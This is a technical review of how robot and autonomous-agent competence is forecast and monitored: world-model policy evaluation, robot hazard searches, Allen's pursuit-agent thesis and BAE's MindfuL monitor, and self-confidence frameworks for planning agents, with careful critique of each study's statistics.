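*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation. The team used a world model to generate 4,186 runs of 30 seconds with eight policies, beginning with starting images from real RoboArena episodes. GPT-4o scored each run from 0 to 5. A run gets 5 for success, 2 for approaching the right object, and 3 or 4 if the policy reaches the object but the generated video then goes wrong, for example because the object vanishes. These scores correlate at 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, compared with 0.901 for plain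 success rates. Partial credit is a sensible way to avoid lowering a policy's score for the world model's mistakes, but an operator can't read a success rate from it.

| Study | Policies | Real results used for comparison | Scoring of generated runs | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 | 1,600+ trials, 5 tasks | People, success or failure | 0.86 across four changes to the scene, for one policy |
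| Li and colleagues | 4 | 1,000+ trials, 5 tasks | Gemini 2.0, success or failure | 0.94 across policies, average of three tasks |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | RoboArena leaderboard | GPT-4o, 0 to 5 | 0.989 across policies (0.901 for success rates) |

These correlations are uncertain despite the thousands of runs, because each policy contributes only one data point. With eight policies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.901 is roughly 0.54 to 0.98. Both correlations also fell when Jeon and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, from 0.989 to 0.944 and from 0.901 to 0.876.

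A correlation also depends on how different the policies are. A policy that nearly always works is easy to rank above one that hardly ever does. When Choromanski and colleagues tested their policies on unfamiliar objects, all of them did badly and the simulator distinguished between them less reliably. Developers often face this harder problem, since successive versions of a policy tend to perform similarly.

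#### Errors in success rates

World models can err in either direction. The Veo simulator underestimated real performance, while *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the world models it compared overestimated it. That study tested three policies, with five real and 11 generated runs for each policy and task, so each real run accounts for a fifth of a policy's real average on a task. Because no standard correction can work for every simulator, engineers have to measure their own simulator's bias with paired trials, as SureSim does.

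#### Errors in single runs

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) uses a stricter test that scores world models on individual runs, so being right only on average isn't enough to do well. The benchmark has 2,989 recorded real runs across eight tasks, including both successes and failures. Human annotators compare each generated run with its real counterpart. They give it 2 or 3 points, depending on video quality, if both end the same way, and 0 or 1 if they don't.

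A video can look realistic and still score poorly. Background stability, a common measure of video quality, had a correlation of −0.45 with this score, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. Ma and colleagues also found that competing world models often overestimated success, producing plausible videos in which poor movements still succeeded. Their own model's estimates were closer to the real success rates, but they still list optimism about failures involving contact as a problem to solve.

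Single runs are probably so hard to predict because of physical contact, since whether a grasp holds can depend on a few millimetres or on friction that cameras cannot detect. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) reproduced the robot arm's movements well and preserved the ranking of policies, but had difficulty generating realistic interactions with objects. In one of the Veo simulator's videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

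Errors also accumulate, because each generated frame becomes the input for the next. Ma and colleagues used a standard metric to measure the difference between generated and real frames over 40 seconds. Even in a version with added memory, the difference tripled between the first eight seconds and the last eight.

### Searching for failures before deployment

Red teaming means looking for failures on purpose. Predictive red teaming, which Majumdar and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this without running the robot. An image editor changes a photograph of the workspace, for instance by altering the background, and software uses how anomalous the edited image is to predict how much the policy's performance will drop. Badithela and colleagues report that the method's rankings of such changes correlate strongly with real results. The method takes few resources, but an anomalous image is an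 imperfect sign of failure.

Choromanski and colleagues also edited images, but they ran the policy for the whole episode in their world model. They covered the table with a coloured cloth, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or asked for an object the policy had never handled. They then rebuilt the scenes on a real table. For their best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most, and the real trials confirmed this order. The videos also suggested that many of the failures with new objects happened because the robot reached for a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

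The same team searched for dangerous behaviour in generated scenes. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still lying on it. Both behaviours occurred again when the team restaged the scenes with real props. This is good evidence that the search finds real hazards, and it found these before anyone's hand was put at risk. The search does not measure how many hazards it missed, or how often the robot would behave this way in use.

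Li and colleagues propose a simpler safety check, which is to treat it as a warning when the generated video breaks up into a mosaic. This happened when one policy threw both of the robot's arms straight up. The check may catch very abnormal movements, but it could miss a smooth, ordinary reach towards someone's hand, because the video might stay clear.

### Training policies that are easier to assess

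The methods so far take the policy as given. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, change the policy itself. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the total is its return. Their method maximises

expected return − β × (average squared error of the evaluator's forecast)

The evaluator is a second model that uses the policy's scores in a short test from a few fixed starting points to forecast the policy's average return from other starting points. This forecast is more detailed than a single overall success rate, but it is still an average over many possible runs. The number β sets how much weight training gives to predictability.

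If the evaluator is fixed, making a policy more predictable by raising β, the weight on evaluation error, can't improve its return. The best policy under a larger β must have an evaluation error at least as low as that of the best policy under a smaller β. Because the second policy is the best under the smaller β despite an error at least as high, its return must be at least as high too. In experiments on three simple video games, raising β with a fixed evaluator made forecasts more accurate and returns lower.

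Training the evaluator alongside the policy largely removed this drawback. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies and compared the forecasts with those of standard methods, which estimate the return of an ordinarily trained policy from logged data.

| Simulated body | Forecast error, evaluation-aware training | Forecast error, best standard method | Return relative to ordinary training |
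|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4.2 | 5.3 | 1.05 |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 13.9 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 16.5 | 15.8 | 1.00 |

The forecasts were much better for the arm, somewhat better for the runner and no better for the walker. In a separate navigation task, the short test took place in an open field, while the real task had obstacles and steps half as long. The forecast error was 1.65, against 2.11 for the best standard method applied to an ordinary policy. All of these experiments were in simulation, so nobody knows yet whether a policy trained this way stays predictable on a physical robot, where the evaluator would have to handle differences that were not in either model's training.

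### Untested conditions and wear

All of these forecasts start from conditions that someone chose. For example, an image editor adds fog to a photograph only if someone asks for it. Jeon and colleagues tried to go beyond the laboratory by editing their starting images to show eight extreme settings, including a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and an underwater station. The policies' scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. They took this as a sign that the method could reliably assess policies before deployment in such places.

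That conclusion doesn't follow, because the leaderboard has no trials in those settings. The correlation shows that the policies ranked in roughly the same order as in ordinary rooms. A world model that changed the scenery and ignored everything else about working underwater would give the same result.

The robot also changes after testing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a learned skill may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes. For example, if the rubber pads on a gripper wear smooth, every policy may drop more objects. The ranking from before deployment could still be correct even though every estimated success rate is now too high, and a simulator that models new pads will keep producing the old estimates. Engineers can repeat the paired trials on the worn robot, but between trials only observations made during operation can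 reveal the change.

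## The simulation study that drew the distinction

Allen's thesis covers both ways of judging competence in two experiments run entirely in simulation. The first assesses how well a learned agent chases a moving target by looking back over finished games. The second involves predicting results one camera image at a time. A small robot's image classifier checks for obstacles while MindfuL, BAE's monitoring software for DARPA, estimates whether the classifier is right.

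### The pursuit game

The game takes place on a flat map. The pursuer wins if it gets within 50 metres of the target. It loses if 500 seconds pass first or if the gap grows beyond 1,200 metres. The target doesn't react to the pursuer and moves in a nearly straight line at a nearly constant speed. The pursuer can go no faster than 2 metres per second, while the target's top speed may be as high as 8, so the pursuer often has to steer for a point the target hasn't reached yet.

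The pursuer's sensors are also poor. Each second they return a distance with a typical error of 50 metres and a direction with a typical error of 3 degrees. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, estimates the target's position and velocity from these readings, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. A neural network takes all of this as input, plus the pursuer's own position and velocity, and outputs an acceleration and a change of heading. The network was trained by reinforcement learning over 30,000 games. Each second it lost points in proportion to the pursuer's distance from the target. A loss deducted another 1,500 points, and a capture added 1,500 minus the number of seconds it took.

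In 5,000 test games from random starting positions, the agent made more than twice as many captures as a rule that always steers straight at the target. The rule did about as well as the agent only when the pursuer started ahead of the target, because steering straight at the target works from there.

Allen also compared the agent with a version that had no information about uncertainty. After 10,000 training games each, the full version won 1,011 of 5,000 test games and the reduced version won 252. Allen takes this as evidence for including uncertainty, but the reduced version also lacked velocity estimates. A pursuer is clearly handicapped without direct information about which way its target is moving, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the uncertainty information.

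### A table of capture rates

Allen sorted the 5,000 test games by starting distance and the target's maximum speed, then calculated the capture rate for each combination. The agent usually caught slow targets that started nearby, and its success rate fell as distance or speed increased. Allen suggests that an unmanned vehicle could use such records to decide whether to chase a target, wait for an easier one or save its energy. One of Allen's examples is missile defence, where interceptors are in short supply.

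Two cells at long distances break the pattern, with capture rates of 40 and 60 percent. Allen explains that each cell contains only five games. For the cell with three captures, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is the capture rate p at which three or more captures in five games would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

This gives a lower end of p ≈ 0.15. The upper end, about 0.95, is the rate at which three or fewer captures would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. The true capture rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent, so this cell is almost no use for deciding whether a pursuer should set off. For the cell with two captures, the interval is about 5 to 85 percent.

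Estimating a rate near 50 percent to within ten points takes about 100 games, so 5,000 games are enough for about 50 cells if the games are divided equally among them. Random starting positions don't divide them equally, but in a simulator the experimenter can choose the starting positions and run 100 games for each cell. Otherwise, the table could show the number of games next to each rate and omit advice for cells with fewer than some minimum number.

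A deployed pursuer would also have to estimate distances and speeds from its sensors, whereas the table uses the values set by the simulator. With an error of 50 metres, the pursuer could easily look up the wrong cell.

### Thirteen strategies

Allen first looked for strategies by eye and found that most of 17 successful chases fitted one of five descriptions. In an "L-shaped" chase, for example, the pursuer approaches at right angles to the target's path and then turns about 90 degrees towards the target. In a "race", the pursuer runs nearly parallel to the target until it catches up.

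The automatic method uses the network's internal activity:

1. Software records the outputs of the network's 700 hidden neurons and its two final outputs at every second of the game. Over 500 seconds, this makes 702 × 500 = 351,000 numbers per game.
2. An algorithm called UMAP reduces these to two numbers, which are the game's position on a map. It links each game to the 100 games with the most similar recordings, then arranges the points so that linked games stay close together.
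3. A second algorithm, k-means, sorts the points into 13 clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
4. A person names the clusters where possible.

Several clusters matched the strategies Allen had picked out by eye. Three contained only wins: the head-on approaches, the L-shaped manoeuvres, and a group with many jagged paths. When Allen ran the same procedure on the agent's actions alone, every cluster contained both wins and losses. This is surprising because the hidden neurons can affect the game only through those actions. Allen concludes that internal activity is more informative about competence than visible behaviour is.

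The clusters are weaker evidence that strategy predicts success. A standard check on how tightly the points group allowed any number of clusters from 9 to 14, and Allen chose 13 because it separated wins from losses best, so some of the separation comes from that choice. One cluster is named "Large distance traveled, no capture", which describes a result as much as a strategy.

The recordings also run to the end of each game, so the clusters group games that are already over. This doesn't explain why internal activity did better than actions, since both recordings cover the whole game. But an online predictor would have to identify the strategy from the first part of a chase, and Allen did not test this in the pursuit game.

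### Commitment

Allen also wanted to measure whether the agent sticks to a plan or wavers. The measure, called commitment, is based on Shannon entropy. For each neuron, the calculation treats the outputs over time as shares of a total and applies the formula

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share that falls at time t. Adding the entropies of all 702 neurons gives what Allen calls volatility, and commitment is volatility with a minus sign. Strictly, Allen calculates volatility from each of several starting times to the end of the game and takes the largest value. The largest value always comes from the longest period, so in practice the measure covers the whole game.

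Wins had significantly higher commitment than either kind of loss, and the agent won every game that scored above −342. But the cluster with the jagged paths had low commitment and won every game. Another cluster had high commitment and frequently lost, because the agent held a straight line in chases it couldn't win.

Entropy probably does not measure wavering at all. The standard software function that Allen used rescales each neuron's outputs so that they add up to 1. A neuron with constant output for 100 seconds then has 100 equal shares and an entropy of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the highest possible value for that period. A neuron that fires for only one second has an entropy of zero. The formula measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over time, so a perfectly steady neuron is rated as the most volatile.

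Game length also affects the score. The same steady neuron has an entropy of 6.2 over 500 seconds. Captures end a game early, whereas a loss on time always lasts the full 500 seconds, so wins would tend to score higher than those losses even if the agent stayed steady in both. Losses on distance can also end early, so length may explain less of the gap between them and wins. Comparing games of equal length would show how much of the gap is not due to length.

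The threshold of −342 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any measure has a score above which every game is a win, as long as its top-scoring game is a win. The threshold would need testing on games that weren't used to find it.

Even a sound threshold would not help during a chase, because commitment is calculated over the whole game. Allen acknowledges this and says that live use would require forecasting the network's future activity. The definition also allows shorter periods, so commitment could be calculated live over, say, the last 20 seconds, but that would be a different measure and would need its own test. The work on strategies and commitment later became a peer-reviewed article, *Uncovering Strategies and Commitment Through Machine Learning System Introspection* (2023), which still reports a significant correlation between commitment and performance.

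### How MindfuL prepares its predictions

The second experiment uses a simulated ground robot with a camera. The robot detects obstacles with AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs only "blocked" or "free". The correct output is "blocked" if the simulated laser scanner finds an obstacle within six metres. The simulated settings include rain, night and ground covered in lava.

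According to BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust in machine learning systems* (2020), the first release of MindfuL gave users a basic way to detect that a system had entered an environment it had not trained for. The version in Allen's thesis also predicts strategy and performance. Its offline preparation has four main steps:

1. **Describe the images.** Software converts each training image into a mixture of "topics", which are groups of visual features that tend to occur together.
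2. **Store the cases.** A database keeps each image's topic mixture, along with the strategy the recogniser used and whether its answer was right.
3. **Define the strategies.** UMAP and k-means sort the outputs of 4,096 neurons in the recogniser's second-to-last layer into 11 clusters. People could interpret nine of them, such as "shadow detection" and "red objects/wall".
4. **Train the predictors.** One model learns to predict the strategy from the topic mixture. Another learns to predict whether the recogniser will be right, using the topic mixture and the recogniser's own estimate that the path is blocked.

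The topics come from the hierarchical Dirichlet process, a technique for analysing text. Given a collection of documents, it finds groups of words that often appear together and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. MindfuL treats each image as a document and small visual details, sorted by their position in the frame, as its words.

The engineers don't have to set the number of topics in advance. In the basic form of the process, when n items are already in groups, the next item joins an existing group with probability (size of group)/(n + α) and starts a new one with probability α/(n + α). With 98 items and α = 2, the chance of a new group is 2 in 100. A larger α produces more groups. The engineers freeze the topics after training.

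The topics don't necessarily correspond to anything a person would recognise. The team spent about four and a half hours adding labels such as "dark" and "building close". Topic 9 received the label "volcano" automatically, because AlexNet's original categories include volcanoes and the topic was prominent in the lava scenes.

### What MindfuL does with a new image

During operation, MindfuL goes through five steps:

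1. It converts the new image into a mixture of the frozen topics.
2. It compares this mixture with every stored case, counts the similar ones and looks up how well the recogniser did on them.
3. It predicts the recogniser's strategy and the probability that its answer is right.
4. It estimates which topics had the most influence on each prediction.
5. It shows the results to the user, with the advice to continue normal operation or the message "manual override recommended".

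The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy. If P(x) is the share of topic x in the new image and Q(x) its share in a stored one, then

D = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

In an invented example with two topics, the new image is 70 percent "dark" and 30 percent "wall". A stored image with a 60/40 mixture has a divergence of about 0.02, so it is very similar, while one with a 10/90 mixture has a divergence of about 1.03. In one of Allen's examples, MindfuL found 8,312 similar training images and described the situation as "familiar" and "suitable". In another, the robot was in the rain with a building close on its left, and the predicted chance of a correct answer was 51 percent.

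With 10,000 stored cases, the whole process took 1.83 seconds. Allen considers this faster than a user would want, which seems reasonable for sorting photographs. But a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 2.7 metres in that time, nearly half the six metres within which an obstacle counts, and the operator would still need time to react.

For the fourth step, MindfuL uses SHAP, which calculates how much adding a given topic to the information already available changes a prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the topics could be added. In the performance predictor, the recogniser's estimate that the path was blocked had by far the most influence, and the topics differed little from one another in theirs. Allen suspects that the predictor needs all the topics together. Whatever the reason, the result gives little support to an explanation such as "performance is low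 because of the rain".

The strategy predictor relied more clearly on particular topics. Two topics associated with dark images counted against "shadow detection", which makes sense, but Allen could not identify a meaning for one of the topics in its favour.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Allen illustrates the intended use with a person and a machine searching 1,000 photographs for aeroplanes. MindfuL finds that 100 of the images resemble nothing in the training data and passes them to the person. It predicts poor performance on ten of the others and passes those to the person too. The machine processes the remaining 890, and the person can spot-check its answers.

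These numbers are made up, but the example shows that the scheme depends on two different abilities. Detecting the 100 unfamiliar images requires only a record of the training images, but finding the ten difficult familiar images requires a performance predictor that works on images it has never seen.

For the first ability, Allen simulated a camera falling out of its housing on the robot. For the same scene, the number of similar stored cases dropped from about 10,000 to about 200, so MindfuL detected a major change without any training on broken cameras. Allen had suggested this use earlier, in an interview for Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*, explaining that data from a degraded sensor would look like a new environment.

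The result is encouraging, although a camera that falls out of its housing is an easy fault to detect. One event also can't show how often MindfuL would raise an alarm over harmless changes, or whether it would detect a slightly dirty lens. A more demanding test would compare the number of similar cases with the recogniser's mistakes across many images, including some with obstacles that did not appear in training.

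### How accurate the predictions were

The strategy predictor was right on 30,561 of about 48,000 images, or 64 percent. Allen compares this with an 11 percent chance of guessing correctly, though a random choice among 11 strategies would be right about 9 percent of the time. The base rate, here the share of images in the largest cluster, is a more useful comparison than either.

There are also about as many images as in the training set, and Allen doesn't say that they were new to the predictor. Merging the strategies that the predictor often confused would raise its accuracy to about 85 percent, but guessing correctly would also be easier with only four groups left.

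The answers treated as correct are uncertain. Allen reports that new images don't always fit properly into the UMAP map, and that the "true" strategy assigned to an image sometimes looked wrong to people. A prediction could count as a mistake because the map was wrong, or as a success when both were wrong.

Performance can be checked against a firmer standard, because the laser scanner shows whether there is an obstacle. On the training images, the recogniser was right 45,951 times out of 48,034, or 96 percent. The performance predictor misjudged whether the recogniser was right on 1.2 percent of them, while always predicting "correct" would have been wrong on 4.3 percent. This is a clear improvement, but the predictor had trained on these same images and may have memorised many of the recogniser's mistakes.

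Allen then tested both on images with new obstacles and different obstacle arrangements. The recogniser's accuracy fell to 69 percent and the predictor's to 68 percent, although the chapter's summary also gives 69 for the predictor. Allen describes this as much better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but neither accuracy beats the base rate of 69 percent.

The predictor could still have had some skill. Let a be the share of images on which it warned and the recogniser was wrong, and b the share on which it warned and the recogniser was right. Its accuracy is then

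a + (0.69 − b) = 0.68

so b = a + 0.01. This means that false alarms outnumbered correct warnings by about one image in every hundred, but it doesn't determine how many warnings there were. All the rows in this table give an accuracy of 68 percent:

| Images with a warning | Recogniser's errors caught | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4% | 5% | 4% | 0.51 |
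| 32% | 50% | 24% | 0.63 |
| 63% | 100% | 46% | 0.77 |

A predictor can be useful even if its accuracy does not beat the base rate. The first two rows describe a predictor that is practically useless. In the last two, nearly half the warnings are correct, while the recogniser is wrong on only 31 percent of images overall, so a warning would give the user some information.

The upper rows seem more likely, since the predictor was trained on images that the recogniser got wrong only 4 percent of the time. If it kept warning at that rate, it would have caught about one in twenty of the new errors. But this is a guess, and the two accuracy figures aren't enough to confirm it.

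### The 2022 results

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports much higher scores for a later version. Its recogniser estimated the distance to obstacles, and the simulated vehicle had to manoeuvre if one was within eight metres. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the recogniser on half of them. They also used data on strategy and performance to create the topics, which they say made them much more useful.

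| Measure | What it assesses | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that affect competence | More than 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the right strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the likely distribution of strategies |
| Fidelity | Whether its performance estimates fall within the expected range, scored with the Brier score | 80% with a simple summary of conditions, 99% with full detail |

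The rise in single-strategy correctness from 64 to 90 percent may be a real improvement, but Planer and Sierchio don't give the number of strategies or the share of images in the largest one, so there is no base rate to compare it with. The 100 percent score is for an easier task, in which the system predicts the spread of strategies under given conditions instead of choosing one.

The fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the recogniser failed. The paper doesn't explain how it converts a Brier score, for which lower is better, into a percentage. If fidelity is one minus the Brier score and the recogniser fails 1 percent of the time, a forecast that always gives a 1 percent chance of failure would score 99 percent.

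Planer and Sierchio say they measured the recogniser's competence on the training images, but they don't say whether the scores for coverage, correctness and fidelity come from those images or from the other half. They also don't give the number of trials. The source of the scores matters because Allen's performance predictor was 31 percentage points less accurate on new images than on training images. It matters more in the later version, where strategy and performance data from the training images may have helped shape the topics.

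The paper also describes a fourth measure, reliability, which is how often the recogniser meets requirements set by an operator. For example, an operator might require that in sunny conditions the vehicle detect 99 percent of obstacles in time to avoid them. MindfuL would recognise the sunny conditions, estimate the recogniser's chance of missing a nearby obstacle, and suggest an alternative to the operator or the vehicle if the requirement was at risk. Reliability is closer than accuracy to what an operator needs to know, but the paper gives no score for it.

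In 2020, BAE Systems expected to demonstrate MindfuL on prototype hardware by the end of the year, and Avionics International reported that the team was pursuing applications in vehicle convoys and in target recognition in satellite images. In 2022, Planer and Sierchio planned to extend the approach to drone swarms. The accuracy figures in both the thesis and the 2022 paper come from simulated images.

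## Experiments with agents that assess their own chances before and during a task

MindfuL assesses a new situation by finding similar cases in its records. An agent that plans with a model of its task can instead simulate its plan many times before starting the task and see how the runs end.

This is the basis of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that Israelsen and colleagues developed. Their running example is a truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. Roadside sensors give a rough idea of where the gang is. A dispatcher who doesn't know how the truck's software works has to decide whether to send the truck.

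A delivery can fail for several reasons, so the framework scores five factors separately.

| Factor | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the software turned the dispatcher's wishes into the right goals |
| Model and data validity | Whether the truck's model of the roads and the gang matches reality |
| Solver quality | Whether the planner finds good enough routes with the computing power it has |
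| Outcome assessment | Whether the plan is likely to lead to acceptable results |
| Past experience | How the truck did on similar deliveries |

Israelsen and colleagues developed formulas for outcome assessment and solver quality, and later work added one for model validity. The other two factors are harder to quantify.

### Outcome assessment

The evaluator first sets the lowest acceptable result. The agent then simulates the task many times and calculates two averages over all the runs. U is the average amount by which results exceed the standard, counting runs below it as zero. L is the average amount by which they fall short, counting runs above it as zero. The score runs from −1 to 1:

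score = (U − L) / (U + L)

In an invented example, the truck earns 1,000 points for arriving. It loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and 100 for each step on the road. The standard is to break even. In six of ten simulated runs, the truck arrives after four steps and scores 600 points. In the other four, the gang catches it after three steps and it scores −1,300.

U = 0.6 × 600 = 360

L = 0.4 × 1,300 = 520

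score = (360 − 520) / (360 + 520) ≈ −0.18

The score is negative even though the truck usually arrives, because a capture loses more points than a delivery gains. If the truck and roads stay the same but the dispatcher would accept a loss of up to 500 points, U rises to 660, L falls to 320 and the score becomes 0.35.

This score is not a probability, so nobody can check its calibration directly. A simpler version counts runs instead of points. If the truck meets the standard with probability p, the score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.2 here and converts back to 60 percent. This version suits tasks that either succeed or fail. The points version accounts for the size of gains and losses, but it can give the same score to frequent small gains with a rare large loss as to frequent small losses with a rare large gain.

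In one set of 10,000 simulated deliveries, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the score was below zero. The truck was following the best possible plan for its model, so the poor result was due to the roads and the starting positions. On other road networks, the score rose with the number of escape routes.

Someone had to program the roads and the gang's habits into this model. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) uses a learned world model instead. Like the world models that generate test videos for robot arms, it learns from recordings how the situation tends to change after each action, so it can learn only from what those recordings contain. The agent uses the model to simulate runs, then scores them as it would score runs in a hand-written simulator. Israelsen and colleagues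 report that the resulting forecasts of success were well calibrated on various tasks in noisy environments.

### Solver quality

A low outcome score may mean that the task is too hard for any planner or that the truck's plan is poor. Solver quality helps to tell these apart by comparing the truck's planner with a "trusted" planner that uses more computing power than the truck has available. Engineers run the trusted planner on many sample tasks in advance, then train a model to predict how well it would do on a new one. Israelsen and colleagues used 341 randomly generated road networks to train two neural networks, one to predict the trusted planner's average reward and the other to predict the uncertainty around it.

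The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two reward distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all:

difference in quality = ± √(gap between average rewards / range of rewards) × Hellinger distance

The sign is positive if the truck's planner does better. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but its worked values follow this rule. Suppose the two planners average 1 and 2 points with almost no variation. Their Hellinger distance is nearly 1, but the gap is trivial if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000. Dividing the gap by that range and taking the square root reduces it to about 0.02. The last step converts the result to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the truck's planner is as good as the trusted planner.

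On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked at least six steps ahead did about as well as a trusted planner that looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, only planners that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched a trusted planner that looked 25 ahead. A planner that works well in small towns could therefore do poorly in a city, and the score would reflect this. A planner that looked only one step ahead still scored 0.83 on the larger network, possibly because planners that look a moderate number of steps ahead wait to avoid the gang and lose points by waiting.

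These two tests ran every planner directly, so they didn't depend on the learned predictions. Two other tests used the predictions, but only on the smaller network. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reports that in an online study of 255 people, those who saw either score made better dispatching decisions.

### Reassessing after a surprise

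Both scores date from before departure, so they don't include debris that falls across the route later. The agent could repeat the simulation at every step, but that wastes computing time when nothing has changed. Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, the method in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, repeats it only after a surprise:

1. Before the task, the agent simulates it many times, reports its confidence, and stores the predicted range of each monitored variable at every time step.
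2. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment and calculates a surprise index.
3. If the lowest index among the variables is above a threshold, it carries on.
4. Otherwise, it simulates the rest of the task from its present state, stores the new predictions and reports its new confidence.

The surprise index is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed, so a low index means a big surprise. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will have travelled 5 metres after ten seconds, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the robot has travelled 4.5 metres, the index is 0.32. If it has travelled 4 metres, the index is about 0.046, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the agent simulates again.

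Even a perfect model would fall below that threshold in 5 percent of checks on each such variable, so a few needless triggers are almost certain over a long task. These matter less than they would if each one called a human, because they only cause another round of simulation.

#### The delivery experiment

The 2023 experiment took place on a simulated map of 50 by 50 squares. An agent had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations. Driving over too many craters would break it, and dust made its movements erratic. The agent had learned to drive on an empty map and had no skill at avoiding obstacles, so it protected itself mainly by choosing the right destination. It monitored the number of craters and dust patches within ten squares.

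The experiment compared three ways for an agent to choose a delivery destination: at random, by a single forecast at the start, or by a forecast that it updated after surprises, changing destination if another looked better. The agent attempted 100 deliveries with each method on static maps and another 100 on maps where the obstacles moved at step 10 without its knowledge. On static maps, both forecasting methods beat random choice, with no difference between them. On changing maps, updating the forecast beat both the single forecast and random choice. By the paper's test statistics, the method of choosing accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in delivery results on each kind of map.

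The effect is solid, but the conditions were favourable. The agent's model matched the simulator exactly except for the positions of the obstacles, which the agent could correct by looking. The experiment also didn't include an agent that reassessed at every step, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by reassessing only when triggered.

In a second test, the experimenters added obstacles at step 10 and removed them at step 30 in 100 runs, and did the reverse in another 100. The agent's confidence fell after they added obstacles and rose after they removed them. The test did not measure whether the stated confidence matched the actual success rate.

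#### Tests on a live robot

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes later tests with a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, in a laboratory area of 4 by 10 metres. The robot's world model was a detailed physics simulator. The robot made 20 drives in each of three conditions: it crossed sandbags that the model included, crossed sandbags that the model left out, or met a cardboard box that someone had put in its way. The surprise index, which here also serves as the score for model validity, was significantly lower in the second and third conditions than in the first, so the trigger responded to real surprises.

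The team tested seven threshold values from 0 to 1 in simulation. Higher thresholds caused more reassessments, which reduced the error of the reported confidence (r = −0.75) but increased the share of time spent computing (r = 0.86). Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds, but each new round of simulation took about 46 seconds, and the robot was supposed to finish its whole drive in 60. The team excluded computing time from the driving time, but a robot in a collapsing building couldn't ignore the time it spent computing.

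The "error" in these figures is the difference between forecasts updated occasionally and forecasts that the same simulator updated at every step. If the simulator was wrong about sandbags, both sets of forecasts would be wrong, and this error would not show it. Each forecast came from only ten simulated runs. If five of ten succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 19 to 81 percent, even if the simulator is perfect.

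The paper's first author acted as supervisor in ten demonstrations. When a box blocked the path, the robot stopped and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box by remote control, the robot reported "very good confidence", and it drove on to the goal. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they don't show that the report was necessary, because the supervisor could also see the box on live video.

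### Checking the assumptions behind the robot's decisions

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids repeated simulation. Every decision program relies on assumptions, for example that the camera image is sharp or the wheels run straight. Engineers listed these assumptions and wrote a small checking program for nearly every one. They also added progress measures, such as average speed, to catch problems the list had missed.

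The robot then learns from past runs how violations relate to delays. At any moment, its planner estimates how long the rest of the task would take if every assumption held. The method multiplies this by a correction factor, η:

predicted total time = time so far + planned time remaining × η

To find η, the software looks up past moments with similar check results and divides the time the rest of each run took by the time planned for it. It gives closer matches more weight. Suppose a robot is 40 seconds into a task with a deadline of 150 seconds, and its planner expects another 60. Four similar moments have η values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The predicted total times are therefore 100, 130, 160 and 220 seconds. The first two meet the deadline, so the predicted chance of success is 0.4 + 0.3 = 70 percent.

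Cao and colleagues tested the method on three robots.

| Robot and task | Standard | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot drives to its charger | 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | 82 runs in two mazes | 82 runs in two other mazes |
| Simulated robot crosses a grid with false beliefs about it | Limits on steps and collisions | 1,650 runs, at most one false belief | 1,500 runs, two false beliefs |
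| Sawyer robot arm arranges nine blocks | 300 seconds | 30 runs | 30 runs |

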